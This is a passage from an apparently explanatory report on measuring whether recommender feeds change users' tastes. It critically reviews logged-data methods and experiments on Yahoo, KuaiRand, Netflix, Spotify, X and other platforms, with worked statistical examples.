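| DIN, static | 0.4534 | 0.6917 | 0.7566 |
| DIN, dynamic | 0.4811 | 0.6738 | 0.7640 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5515 | 0.5678 | 0.7736 |

The dynamic versions got more clicks and produced slightly larger shifts. When most of the training data came from the unbiased policy instead, the static versions produced larger shifts, so updating on recent clicks does not always make an algorithm more manipulative.

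Reinforcement learning produced a shift of 0.77, only 0.12 more than ranking items by initial preference, which produced 0.65. The shift was 0.008 larger with the dynamic version of GRU than with the static version.

Part of the 0.65 may reflect updated predictions rather than changed tastes. The simulated player is a click predictor that takes past behaviour as input, and a good one revises its predictions after each click even if tastes are fixed. In the earlier example, half of an app's users click 80 per cent of sport clips and the other half 10 per cent, so the predictor gives a newcomer a 45 per cent chance of clicking. After one click, she is probably a fan and the prediction rises to 72 per cent. After one ignored clip, it falls to 23 per cent. A benchmark that treats the prediction as the user's taste would record a large shift either way, although only the predictor's information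 changed. The average prediction across all newcomers stays at 45 per cent. The population averages in Carroll and colleagues' method are therefore less prone to this error than a metric that compares each user with her own starting point.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues support the claim that certain rankings alter the responses of click models trained on real users' records. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that recommendations can manipulate real users, which is a broader claim than their experiments support.

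### A budget for influence

The penalty on D discourages shifts without setting a maximum. *Constructive Alignment*, posted in July 2026, proposes a fixed allowance instead. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time t, π the candidate policy and π₀ the baseline. The gap between them is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where d is some measure of distance. The policy is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap exceeds a limit δ. For an educational system, the paper suggests comparing the learner's development with what a human tutor would have produced.

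In the earlier comparison of baselines, a user's click rate on celebrity clips was 18 percentage points higher under the current policy than it would have been under an older one. If that gap of 0.18 lasted, it would use up a budget B of 1 in the sixth week. The same gap would use up twice as much over 20 weeks as over ten, so B means little without a stated period.

δ limits the size of the gap at any moment, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. A policy could widen the gap to δ in one week and then hold it steady without breaking the rule, while a very slow drift would eventually break it. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap grows each week.

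The formula also averages preferences before it compares them. If a policy raised the click rate on left-wing articles from 30 to 50 per cent for half its readers and lowered it from 30 to 10 per cent for the other half, the average would still be 30 per cent. If the baseline left everyone at 30 per cent, the measured influence would be zero even though the readers had polarised. An auditor could avoid this by calculating the gap separately for different kinds of reader.

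Because preferences are hidden, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing people's choices in a fixed decision context, much like the probe clip described earlier. The platform also needs to know what those choices would have been under the baseline. A learned user model could estimate these, but if it understated the gap as much as the model in Carroll and colleagues' test did, a policy could appear to be within its budget when it had used twice that amount.

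The platform could instead keep a randomly chosen group of users on the baseline policy. It would then have to allow for chance, because a distance is never negative, so random errors add up instead of cancelling out. With 1,000 users in each group and a true click rate of 30 per cent in both, the measured gap would average about 1.6 percentage points a week. Over 50 weeks, two policies with identical effects would appear to use up 0.82 of a budget of 1. With 100,000 users in each group, the total would be about 0.08.

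## Logs that contain random recommendations

Some platforms occasionally fill a slot in the feed with an item drawn at random from a fixed pool. The analyst then knows the item's propensity, because each item in a pool of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn, and nothing about the user, recorded or not, can affect the draw. The analyst can also use the item as a probe, because the system did not choose it to suit the user's tastes.

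In the earlier example, the football fan's click rate for sport rises as the system gets better at finding clips about her team. Random slots remove that effect because the share of sport clips in the pool that feature her team stays fixed. Her click rate on random sport clips will therefore be about the same in April and June unless her own responses change. If they do change, the cause can't be identified from the random slots alone.

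### Replaying a random log

Researchers first used random logs to compare recommendation algorithms. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) sketched a method now known as replay, and *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) developed it in full. The analyst feeds logged visits to a new algorithm one at a time. If the algorithm picks the article that the visitor saw, the analyst keeps the visit, counts the click or non-click, and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise the analyst skips the visit.

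When each logged article was chosen uniformly at random from K articles, replay keeps each visit with probability 1/K, regardless of the visitor. Li and colleagues prove that replay then produces any history with the same probability as running the algorithm live, provided that visits are independent draws from a stable population.

For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo's front page showed some visitors articles drawn at random from a pool of about 20, producing about 40 million logged events. Replay can use roughly two million of these events to evaluate any one algorithm. Li and colleagues replayed the policy that Yahoo was running for other visitors at the time, and the replayed click rates closely matched the live ones, both by article and by day.

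To get this match, Li and colleagues had to account for repeated views. The live policy kept a leading article in place for a while, so visitors saw it repeatedly, and the researchers thought visitors might become less likely to click each time. Visitors in the random group usually saw something new. The researchers removed this difference by counting consecutive views of one article by one user as a single view. That was reasonable for comparing policies, but it removed an effect of past recommendations on present responses, which a study of shaping would need to keep.

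Replay also has the weakness of weighting one choice at a time, so in the two-step example it too would estimate 0.55 clicks for "always A" instead of 0.70. An analyst could keep only the users whose whole history matches the policy, but Gao and colleagues note that the Yahoo logs researchers can download have no user identifiers.

### Random videos in Kuaishou's feed

KuaiRand includes user identifiers. Each time Kuaishou's system produced a list of videos for a user in the study, it had a fixed probability of replacing one randomly chosen video with another drawn uniformly from a pool of 7,583, without telling the user. These replacements ran from 22 April to 8 May 2022. The dataset also covers the two weeks before, when there were no replacements.

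KuaiRand contains 1,186,059 random insertions for 27,285 users, about 43 each, and 322 million ordinary recommendations over the month, about 380 per user per day. Gao and colleagues began with more than 200,000 users and dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos. This filter excludes users who disliked the first few and left the app, so the data again has survivorship bias.

Kuaishou does not disclose the probability of an insertion. Once an insertion happens, every video in the pool has the same 1 in 7,583 chance of being chosen, so an analyst can compare randomly inserted videos with one another without knowing the insertion probability. Combining random and ordinary rows in a single weighted estimate would require it.

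Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, point out that the log also omits the video's position in the list and the item it replaced. The analyst therefore can't tell whether a video got a weak response because it was far down the list, or how an insertion changed what the user saw. For example, a random celebrity clip may have replaced another celebrity clip, leaving the amount of celebrity news in the feed unchanged.

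### What ordinary averages get wrong

Zhang and colleagues used KuaiRand to audit a common type of dashboard that ranks content categories by average engagement. They measured the watch ratio, the share of a video's length that a user watches, capped at 1. To make the comparison fair, they restricted the random and ordinary rows to the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, in 38 categories. This left 467,919 random rows and 180,645 ordinary ones. They kept only users whose ordinary recommendations covered at least five categories, which was about half of the available users.

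The average watch ratio was 0.336 for ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for random insertions. The category rankings were more similar than the averages were, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the top ten categories the same in both logs.

Individual rows were still not comparable after the users and videos were matched, because the system decided who saw which video and when. When Zhang and colleagues compared each video across the logs, about 73 per cent of the average gap between the logs remained. The other 27 per cent arose because some videos in a category appeared more often than others in the ordinary log.

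They then tested a simple repair. If user u's average response to category k is

m = α_u + τ_k + γ_uk,

then α_u measures how much the user watches in general, τ_k the general appeal of the category, and γ_uk the user's particular liking for it. Subtracting each user's own average removes α_u. This helps if, for example, the app shows celebrity news mainly to people who watch everything for longer. It doesn't remove γ_uk, so football still looks better than it should if the app shows football mainly to football fans. It also can't correct for the app picking the best football videos.

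Zhang and colleagues subtracted the user averages, then added the overall average from the random log to put the results on the same scale.

| Comparison with the random log | Ordinary averages | Adjusted for user averages |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per category | 0.1935 | 0.0387 |
| Average error, ignoring the overall level | 0.0491 | 0.0387 |
| Rank correlation, watch ratio | 0.78 | 0.79 |
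| Rank correlation, clicks | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation, long views | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The average error fell by 80 per cent, but most of that reduction came from using the random log's overall level. With the level set aside, the error fell by 21 per cent, and the ranking of categories did not reliably improve. Correcting each category separately worked better. When Zhang and colleagues estimated these corrections from the first nine days and applied them to the following eight, the average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025.

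These comparisons measure distortion in dashboards, not preference change, because both sets of averages come from the same people in the same 17 days. If Kuaishou had spent years making its users fonder of celebrity news, that fondness would raise the category's average in both the random log and the ordinary one. The gap between the logs mainly reflects how the system matches videos to viewers and moments, though differences in position may contribute.

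### Random exposure followed by a random probe

To run the probe test described earlier, an app would need to randomise twice. It would first randomly vary how much celebrity news each user sees, so that the groups being compared start with similar tastes. Later it would offer everyone celebrity clips drawn at random from one pool, in the same position, so that the groups face similar clips when the app compares their responses.

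Health researchers run trials with a similar structure. In a micro-randomised trial, an app repeatedly decides at random whether to send each participant a prompt, such as a suggestion to go for a walk. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, provides a way to estimate how one of these prompts affects an outcome at the end of the trial. Applied to a feed, let Aₜ be 1 if random slot t held a celebrity clip and 0 if it held something else, let p be the share of celebrity clips in the pool, and let Y be the user's later response to a random celebrity clip. The effect is

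τ(t) = E[(1(Aₜ = 1)/p − 1(Aₜ = 0)/(1 − p)) Y].

If p is 0.05, a user who got a celebrity clip in slot t has a weight of 20, and every other user has a weight of about −1.05. These weights don't grow with the gap before the probe, as in the earlier estimate of a single early exposure.

Qian's method requires the same three conditions as Bojinov and colleagues' estimator. Random slots guarantee two of them, but not the third, which is that users don't influence one another. The analyst also has to account for users who leave before the probe.

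In a trial of the HeartSteps app, Qian found that early suggestions affected activity at the end of the study more than later ones did, even though more time had passed since the early ones. Walking differs from a preference for videos, but the result is a reason to randomise what new users see instead of starting with people who have used an app for years.

The effect of a slot depends on the feed around it. If Ines watches a random celebrity clip to the end, the recommender may then show her 50 more. A difference at the probe would still mean the app's choices had changed her response, but most of the exposure would have come from the recommender, not the random slot. To isolate the slot's effect, the platform would have to keep responses to random clips out of its user profiles and training data.

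*Outstrumental Variable Regression* (2026), which also uses KuaiRand, notes that selecting videos at random does not randomise their attributes independently. If celebrity clips are shorter than sport clips, users who got more celebrity clips also got more short ones, and the test can't show which attribute mattered.

The amount of exposure also matters. *Treatment Effect Estimation for User Interest Exploration on Recommender Systems* (2024) treats the share of a user's feed given to each category as the treatment, and hypothesizes that very low and very high shares both leave users dissatisfied. A trial with only two levels of exposure could miss this pattern, since interest might rise with a few clips and fall with many.

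### Whether KuaiRand is large enough

KuaiRand records most of what the design needs, including user identifiers, times, categories and uniform draws, but it has too little randomised exposure per user. If celebrity clips made up 5 per cent of the pool and every user got the average number of insertions, each would see about 23 random videos in the first nine days. By chance, 31 per cent of users would get no celebrity clip among them, and the rest would get 1.7 on average. In the remaining eight days, each user would get about one random celebrity clip as a probe.

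With watch ratios averaging 0.133, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be at most about 0.0044. An analyst could reliably detect a difference of about 0.012, or 9 per cent of the average. But each of these users also saw about 3,400 ordinary recommendations in those nine days. One or two extra clips among so many are unlikely to change anyone's response by 9 per cent, so an analyst who found no difference would learn almost nothing about the effect of months of celebrity news.

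Two random slots have only a 1 in 7,583 chance of showing the same video, so the analyst can't rely on repeats and has to treat different videos from a category as the same probe.

An analyst could treat ordinary recommendations as the exposure and use random videos only to measure preferences. Exposure would then vary far more, since some users see hundreds of celebrity clips in a week and others see none. However, measuring preferences with random videos doesn't make users with different histories comparable, so the analyst would still have to adjust for everything that influenced the recommendations.

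An analyst could also track the average response to random videos from week to week. Because these videos are chosen at random, a change in the average would reflect a change in users' behaviour rather than better targeting. But KuaiRand has only 17 days of random videos, and they include China's May Day holiday, when people may watch differently for reasons unrelated to taste.

A platform could collect much better data by varying the feed for longer. Suppose an app gave celebrity clips a tenth of the slots for randomly chosen users over four weeks. At Kuaishou's rate of use, those users would see more than 1,000 celebrity clips. The app could then end the boost, treat all users alike for a while, and insert random clips over the following months to probe users' preferences.

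### Visibility and taste on Netflix

Recommenders often include some variation of their own because they try out uncertain items in order to learn about them. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used this incidental variation at Netflix to separate the effect of recommending a title from the viewer's existing taste for it. Their model gives user i a value for title j on day t of

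u = Aᵢₜ·Bⱼ + bonus + noise.

Bⱼ describes the title and Aᵢₜ the user's preferences, which a neural network computes from the user's full viewing history so far. The bonus applies only if Netflix recommends the title, and its size depends on the title and on how prominent the recommendation is. It includes both the effect of noticing the title and the effect of taking the recommendation as a sign of quality. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users, who chose from about 7,000 titles. They assumed that recommendations were as good as random among users who were similar in the data the recommender used.

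A five-week experiment tested the model on eight arms of about one million users each. Each arm showed more of one type of title, such as unscripted shows, and less of others. The test compared predicted and measured diversion ratios. If the titles that lost prominence lose 100 views and a dating show gains 12, the diversion to that show is 12 per cent. The model was fitted to users in the control group, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental ratios and explained 73 per cent of their variation.

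When Netflix recommends a title to someone, that person is much more likely to watch it than an average user who gets no recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues then split this gap into three parts. They attribute 51.3 per cent of it to selection, meaning that the people who got the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway. They attribute 6.8 per cent to exposure, the effect that the recommendation would have on an average user, and the remaining 41.9 per cent to targeting, the extra effect of a recommendation on the people Netflix chooses.

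Round numbers give nearly the same split. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a title without a recommendation and 3 would watch it with one. Among targeted users, the figures are 16 and 30. The gap between targeted users with a recommendation and average users without one is then 29 viewers per 1,000, of which 15 come from selection, 2 from exposure and 12 from targeting. A recommendation triples viewing among average users, but just over half of the gap arises because the system recommends the title to people who are already interested.

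The targeting figure depends partly on the model's form. The model gives every user the same bonus for a given title in a given place, so a recommendation has a larger effect on some people only because of their existing preferences and the other titles available to them. The experiment supports the model's predictions about which titles gain and lose viewers, but it didn't directly test whether the bonus is the same for every user.

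The bonus disappears as soon as Netflix stops recommending the title, so it measures visibility rather than a change in taste. Shaping would have to appear in Aᵢₜ, which changes after each title a user watches. But a person who watches a baking show may develop a taste for baking or may only reveal one, and Aᵢₜ would change either way. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these possibilities. An analyst could try to separate them by checking whether users who were randomly recommended extra baking shows still chose more of them months after the experiment ended.

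### Withholding recommendations on Spotify

Platforms can also withhold recommendations at random. Spotify does this with a small fraction of its recommendations, and *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan et al., 2026) uses the resulting data to predict which users would find an album or podcast on their own.

Subtracting the withheld group's streaming rate from that of users who received a recommendation would not have given the recommendation's effect, because Spotify credits a recommendation with a stream only if it follows within minutes or hours, but counts streams in the withheld group for two days. If 10 per cent of users stream an album soon after a recommendation, and 10 per cent of the withheld group stream it within two days, the difference is zero even if most of the withheld group took a day longer to find it. The recommendations that Spotify's servers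 sent also differed by about 30 per cent from those that appeared on screen.

Vlontzos and colleagues therefore used the two predictions separately. Their system recommends an item only if the user is likely to stream it after a recommendation and unlikely to stream it otherwise. In a two-week test on millions of users, this reduced the number of recommendations by 7.1 per cent. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.86 to +0.21.

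The test doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that about 93 per cent of Spotify's recommendations already led people to content they would not otherwise have found. The researchers chose the cutoffs to reach a target reduction, so the 7 per cent figure reflects their choice, and many of the other 93 per cent may also have been unnecessary.

A recommendation can increase listening without changing taste. A fan who would have missed a new album may hear it because of a recommendation and like the artist as much as before. Spotify's random withholding could still provide the first half of a test for shaping. If the company later offered the artist's next album in the same way to listeners who had received the first recommendation and those who had not, comparing their responses would show whether that recommendation had a lasting effect.

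### Where to spend a limited amount of randomness

Random recommendations are usually worse than chosen ones. In Zhang and colleagues' matched data, the average watch ratio (viewing time divided by video length) was about 60 per cent lower for random videos than for ordinary recommendations. The overall loss is small if random slots are rare. If one slot in 100 were random, the average watch ratio would fall from 0.336 to 0.334, or by 0.6 per cent. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate from a model that making every Netflix recommendation random would reduce engagement by 16 per cent. They think the true loss would probably be larger, because viewers would come to trust the recommendations less.

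Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study how a platform should randomize its recommendations to estimate a policy's value. Choosing items uniformly at random is safest if the platform knows nothing about users or about which policy it will want to evaluate, but it can waste a lot of data. In a simulation with 10,000 items, the target policy chose among the ten best for each user. Logging only the ten items with the highest estimated reward gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 observations as uniform logging gave from 100,000. However, such a log contains no data on the other 9,990 items.

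When the platform knows both the target policy π and the click rate μ of each item, the most accurate estimate comes from logging each item with probability proportional to

π(a | x) √μ(a, x).

In one of their examples, two items have click rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the target policy shows the less popular one 90 per cent of the time. The formula gives the popular item 25 per cent of the recommendations. The resulting estimate has 24 per cent less variance than one obtained by running the target policy itself, and users click 0.30 times per recommendation instead of 0.18.

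Douglas and colleagues assume that a recommendation affects only the immediate response, so their formula doesn't cover which histories to collect. A test for shaping needs many users with each history being compared, including some who were shown something other than what they seemed to like. In the two-step example, the app would show A to slightly more than half of users at step one, then show the probe, also A, to everyone at step two. With 10,000 users, the standard error of the difference between the two histories would be about 0.009. If the app instead chose each clip to suit the user, perhaps only 100 people would see B and then A, and the standard error would be at least 0.04 no matter how many saw A twice.

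## Experiments on whether recommendations change users

KuaiRand's random videos were too few to reveal much about lasting changes in taste. An experiment can vary far more of what people see, but most recommenders keep adapting to users after the experimental exposure ends. If the groups behave differently a month later, either the users have changed or the recommender is showing the groups different items based on data it has collected about them.

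### Fifty comics in two orders

The comics trial by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because its sequences were fixed in advance. Each participant read 50 comics, ten from each of five series. The series alternated for 40 people and came in blocks of ten for the other 38. Comics within a series always appeared in the same order, so both groups read the same 50. The table gives the mean rating in the alternating group minus the mean in the block group, on the nine-point scale.

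| Series | Everyone (95 per cent interval) | Daily comics readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, liberal | 0.57 (0.30 to 0.84) | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Political, conservative | 0.45 (0.16 to 0.74) | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 (0.04 to 0.55) | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.37) | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 (−0.20 to 0.29) | −0.65 | 0.55 |

Liu and colleagues count the top three differences as significant at the 10 per cent level, corrected for five tests. At the more usual 5 per cent level, only those for the two political series would be significant.

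The intervals are probably too narrow because the researchers resampled individual ratings, which treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. Participants' total scores spanned about 200 points in each group, while the group averages differed by only 15. If those ranges cover most individuals, the standard error of that difference is about 12 points, or 0.25 per comic. The standard error for a single series would typically be at least as large, which would make even the 0.57 difference borderline. Liu and colleagues also report a test that shuffles whole participants between the groups, which should avoid the problem. That test gives a p-value below 0.001 for the 0.57 difference, which is hard to reconcile with so much variation between people.

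The split by reading habits also has two possible explanations. Daily readers preferred blocks in all five series, and less frequent readers preferred alternation in all five. The less frequent readers may tire of a series sooner, or a few generous raters may have landed in one group by chance and raised its ratings for every series. The gap between the two orders widened during the session among less frequent readers, which fits satiation better than a chance imbalance. It stayed about the same among daily readers. If everyone had rated a few comics before the sequences began, the researchers could have adjusted for generosity.

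Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reading 50 comics in one sitting is unusual and may cause boredom. A series shown in one block also falls at a single stage of the half-hour session, so tiredness can affect its ratings more than those of a series spread throughout. The researchers chose comics partly because few people have strong opinions about them, so any effect on ratings may not carry over to music or politics.

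### One reminder to go to bed

The sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied was far larger, and the feed's algorithm kept updating throughout. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform boosted reminder clips, each under 30 seconds long, by 28 celebrities for a random tenth of its users. Each user's boost ended once a reminder appeared in their feed, so nobody got more than one boosted clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others.

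Only 18.5 per cent of the treated group received a reminder clip, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group, so the 14.75 per cent rise in late-night use is an average that mostly covers people who never got one. The paper's estimate for people who received a clip because of the boost is a 93 per cent rise, measured against an average user's late-night viewing. People had to open the app between 1 and 5 a.m. to get the boost, so they presumably already watched more than average at night, which would make the rise smaller relative to their own usual viewing, though still large for one short clip.

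The increase faded slowly. Late-night use was 6.9 per cent higher in the week after the campaign and still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week. Total use was just under 1 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

The effect of the clips lasted for weeks, and the mix of recommendations changed across many of the platform's 38 content categories. Luo and colleagues argue that persuasion or novelty would have produced a brief effect centred on the clips themselves. During the campaign, the share of recommendations devoted to games rose by 3.9 per cent relative to its usual level and the celebrity share by 1.5 per cent, while the share devoted to books fell by 2.4 per cent. The categories that gained most tended to be those already recommended to celebrity fans before the campaign.

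The clips might also have worked as advertisements and made viewers keener on celebrities. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played.

The share played rose in almost every category, but the rise had no clear relation to the category's closeness to celebrity entertainment (p = 0.23). If the clips had advertised celebrity content, the rise should have been largest in the closest categories. The categories' shares of recommendations did rise with closeness (p < 0.001). Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had learned to match videos to viewers better, though they say they cannot fully rule out that users had become more attached to the platform in general.

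This is reasonable evidence against a large change in taste specific to celebrity content, but selection could have hidden a smaller one. The feed added the most clips in categories close to celebrity entertainment, and the extra clips were probably weaker matches than the clips it already recommended. That would have lowered the share of clips played in the same categories where a new taste should have raised it.

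The paper's main evidence against a general attachment to the app is that it found no increase in treated users' viewing of live streams, which are outside the short-video recommender. However, the weekly estimates have a margin of error of about 2.5 per cent, and total app use rose by less than 1 per cent after the campaign. Live viewing could have risen by the same proportion without the researchers detecting it.

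They also expected the feed to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most left to learn about them. The celebrity share of recommendations did rise most in those groups, by 1.1 and 1.7 per cent, but no difference between groups was statistically significant.

The paper's one-sentence argument against habit is that a habit would have repeated users' existing viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of categories. But the clips may have started a new habit of staying up late. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who watched more at night would get more of whatever it recommends at night, even if its estimates of their interests had not changed. This could cause a rise in games and anime and a fall in civic news and books.

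The figures for the eight weeks after the campaign give some support to this alternative. The celebrity share was only 0.6 per cent above its usual level, while the games share was still 3.9 per cent above. That is odd if the system had mainly detected an interest in celebrities. Comparing the two groups' recommendations at the same hour of the day would help to settle the question.

### Holding the feed still

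Evidence that the feed changed can't rule out a change in the users, because a new taste would also have changed the feed.

To separate the two, a platform could randomise twice. It would decide by lot who gets the reminder and, separately, whose profile the recommender may update afterwards. The late-night minutes per day might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Profile frozen before the campaign | Profile keeps learning |
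|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 18 | 20 |
| Reminder | 19 | 23 |

With the profile frozen, the reminder adds one minute. The recommender has no new information about these users, so the extra minute comes from a change in their behaviour. With learning switched on, the reminder adds three minutes, and the other two minutes depend on how the recommender responds. Luo and colleagues' experiment covers only the conditions in the right-hand column, so it measures only the total increase.

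The two extra minutes could still come from the recommender detecting a taste users already had or amplifying a new one. To find out whether a taste had changed, the platform would need to run the probe test on all four groups. It would also have to freeze the shared parts of the model, or users with frozen profiles could still get a different feed.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

A survey can measure people's views without depending on what a feed offers them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used surveys to study American users of X in the summer of 2023. At the time, X offered a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Without help from X, the researchers paid participants to use one of the two feeds, chosen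 at random, for about seven weeks.

Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95 per cent interval) | Algorithm switched off |
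|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the changes from switching off was statistically significant. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so the data rule out an equally large shift back. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility between supporters of the two parties. The shift from switching on seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans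 and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Some participants used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. A post in the algorithmic feed was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be conservative and 1.0 point more likely to be liberal than a post in the other feed. Posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 5.9 points more common.

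Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts that people followed. Participants who switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these participants' chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 15.5). This estimate comes from the small group who ran the extension at the end. If people keep following these accounts after they switch the algorithm off, they still see much of what it led them to, and their views are unlikely to move back.

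However, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often university-educated and heavier users of X than those in the other half of the experiment. Reweighting the sample to match on such characteristics left the results intact, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for a group of chronological users and then off again for some of them. In this experiment, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed were still using it when they answered the final survey, so the survey couldn't measure how long the shift would last without it.

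The study is good evidence that a ranking policy can change what people think and whom they choose to follow, but it doesn't show that X benefited from those changes. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on, but the algorithm also selected posts with nearly five times as many likes on average. People might have spent more time with such posts even if their opinions had stayed the same.

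### Taking personalisation away

Many experiments remove a ranking that people have used for a long time, as did the half of the X study that found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in which replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. If a ranking has lasting effects, removing it a few years later may not undo them.

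*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes a much larger experiment of this kind on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which it calls TipTop. The platform replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while another 6 million kept the usual algorithm. To measure hostility towards India's Muslim minority, Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that an automated classifier scored as abusive.

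Over a month, users with random feeds spent 35 per cent less time on the platform, saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts and shared 20 per cent fewer toxic posts. Because sharing fell by less than viewing, the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing it rose. Kalra reports a rise of 18 per cent, but calculating it from the two totals gives about 10 per cent, so the reported figure probably weights users differently. A survey found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and its sample was large enough to detect a difference of five percentage points.

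Kalra interprets these results as evidence that tastes are largely fixed and that people seek out what they like when the feed stops supplying it. The higher sharing rate doesn't require a change in taste. People are more likely to share a hostile post they searched for than one they came across while scrolling, so the average sharing rate rises as searching replaces recommendations.

The results are weaker evidence that the algorithm had never shaped anyone's preferences. Users who had previously been least exposed to toxic content saw about 13 toxic posts in the month instead of 10 and did not share more of them, but three extra posts are very little added exposure. Exposure changed much more for users who had seen the most, from 38 posts to about 19, but any taste they had acquired from years of recommendations could easily persist through one month without them.

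Experiments on YouTube-style recommendations, published in *PNAS* in 2025, also found only limited short-term effects on polarisation. The choice of outcome may matter as much as the length of exposure. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks of the algorithm changed opinions on policy and current events but not hostility between the parties, so measuring only polarisation would have shown no political effect.

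### When treated users train the control group's feed

Like the probe test, an ordinary experiment assumes that users don't influence one another. A recommender can violate this assumption because it trains on everyone's responses together. According to Luo and colleagues, treated users' clicks can change the parts of the model that all users share, or make particular videos more popular and so raise their ranking for everyone.

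Suppose a celebrity campaign raises treated users' viewing by 2 per cent through their own profiles. It also raises the shared model's estimate of how appealing celebrity clips are, which would increase everyone's viewing by 5 per cent if all users were treated. With only a tenth of users treated, this shared effect might be 0.5 per cent. Viewing then rises by 2.5 per cent in the treated group and 0.5 per cent in the control group. The measured difference is 2 per cent, although treating everyone would have raised viewing by 7 per cent.

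Luo and colleagues argue that such interference was small. Only a tenth of users were treated, the boost affected about one in 400 of their daily recommendations, the platform updated its models in batches, and a user's profile depends mainly on that user's own history. They add that any interference would make their estimates too low.

That holds if the shared model moves both groups in the same direction as the treatment, which may not happen in other experiments. Suppose a platform tests a feed with more unfamiliar clips. These clips directly reduce treated users' clicks by 1 per 100, but what the model learns from them raises everyone's clicks by 3 per 100. Compared with running no test, treated users gain 2 clicks and control users gain 3, so the experiment shows a loss of 1.

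Interference also makes preference shaping harder to detect. If the control group's feed starts to include more celebrity clips too, a later probe compares two groups that have both had extra exposure. The platform could avoid this by training a separate copy of the model for each group on only that group's data. The groups would need to be about the same size, since a model trained on a tenth of the users would probably perform worse than one trained on the rest. Interference was a minor concern in the X experiment because its 4,965 participants were too few to have much influence on X's ranking.

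Shared training doesn't invalidate the probe test on a log with complete histories and correct propensities, because a user's response depends on what she saw and not on whose clicks led the system to show it. But an analyst can't use the log to find out how a different policy would change as it retrained on the clicks it produced. Off-policy estimates usually describe a fixed target policy, while a deployed recommender keeps changing.

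### Clicking to teach the feed

Users also know that their feeds learn from them, and some choose their clicks accordingly. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay on it. The algorithm optimises for the time she spends.

Suppose Ines watches a celebrity clip for 50 seconds on average and a cooking clip for 20, although she values cooking more. If she opens every clip, recommending celebrity clips produces more watch time. If she opens every cooking clip but only a fraction f of the celebrity clips, each recommended celebrity clip produces 50f seconds on average, compared with 20 for a cooking clip. Recommending cooking clips therefore produces more watch time when f is below 0.4.

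Ines gives up some enjoyment when she skips the celebrity clips. Shirali proves that steering the algorithm benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and that other users end up with the feed that best serves the algorithm's objective. A small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click to register dislike, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. The paper is theoretical, but it cites work by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as empirical evidence that users behave strategically.

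Ines used to open every celebrity clip and now opens fewer than 40 per cent of them. In a log, she would appear to have lost interest, but she enjoys the clips as much as ever. A user can also appear interested in articles she doesn't want to read, because she clicks on them to get the app to offer more on the subject.

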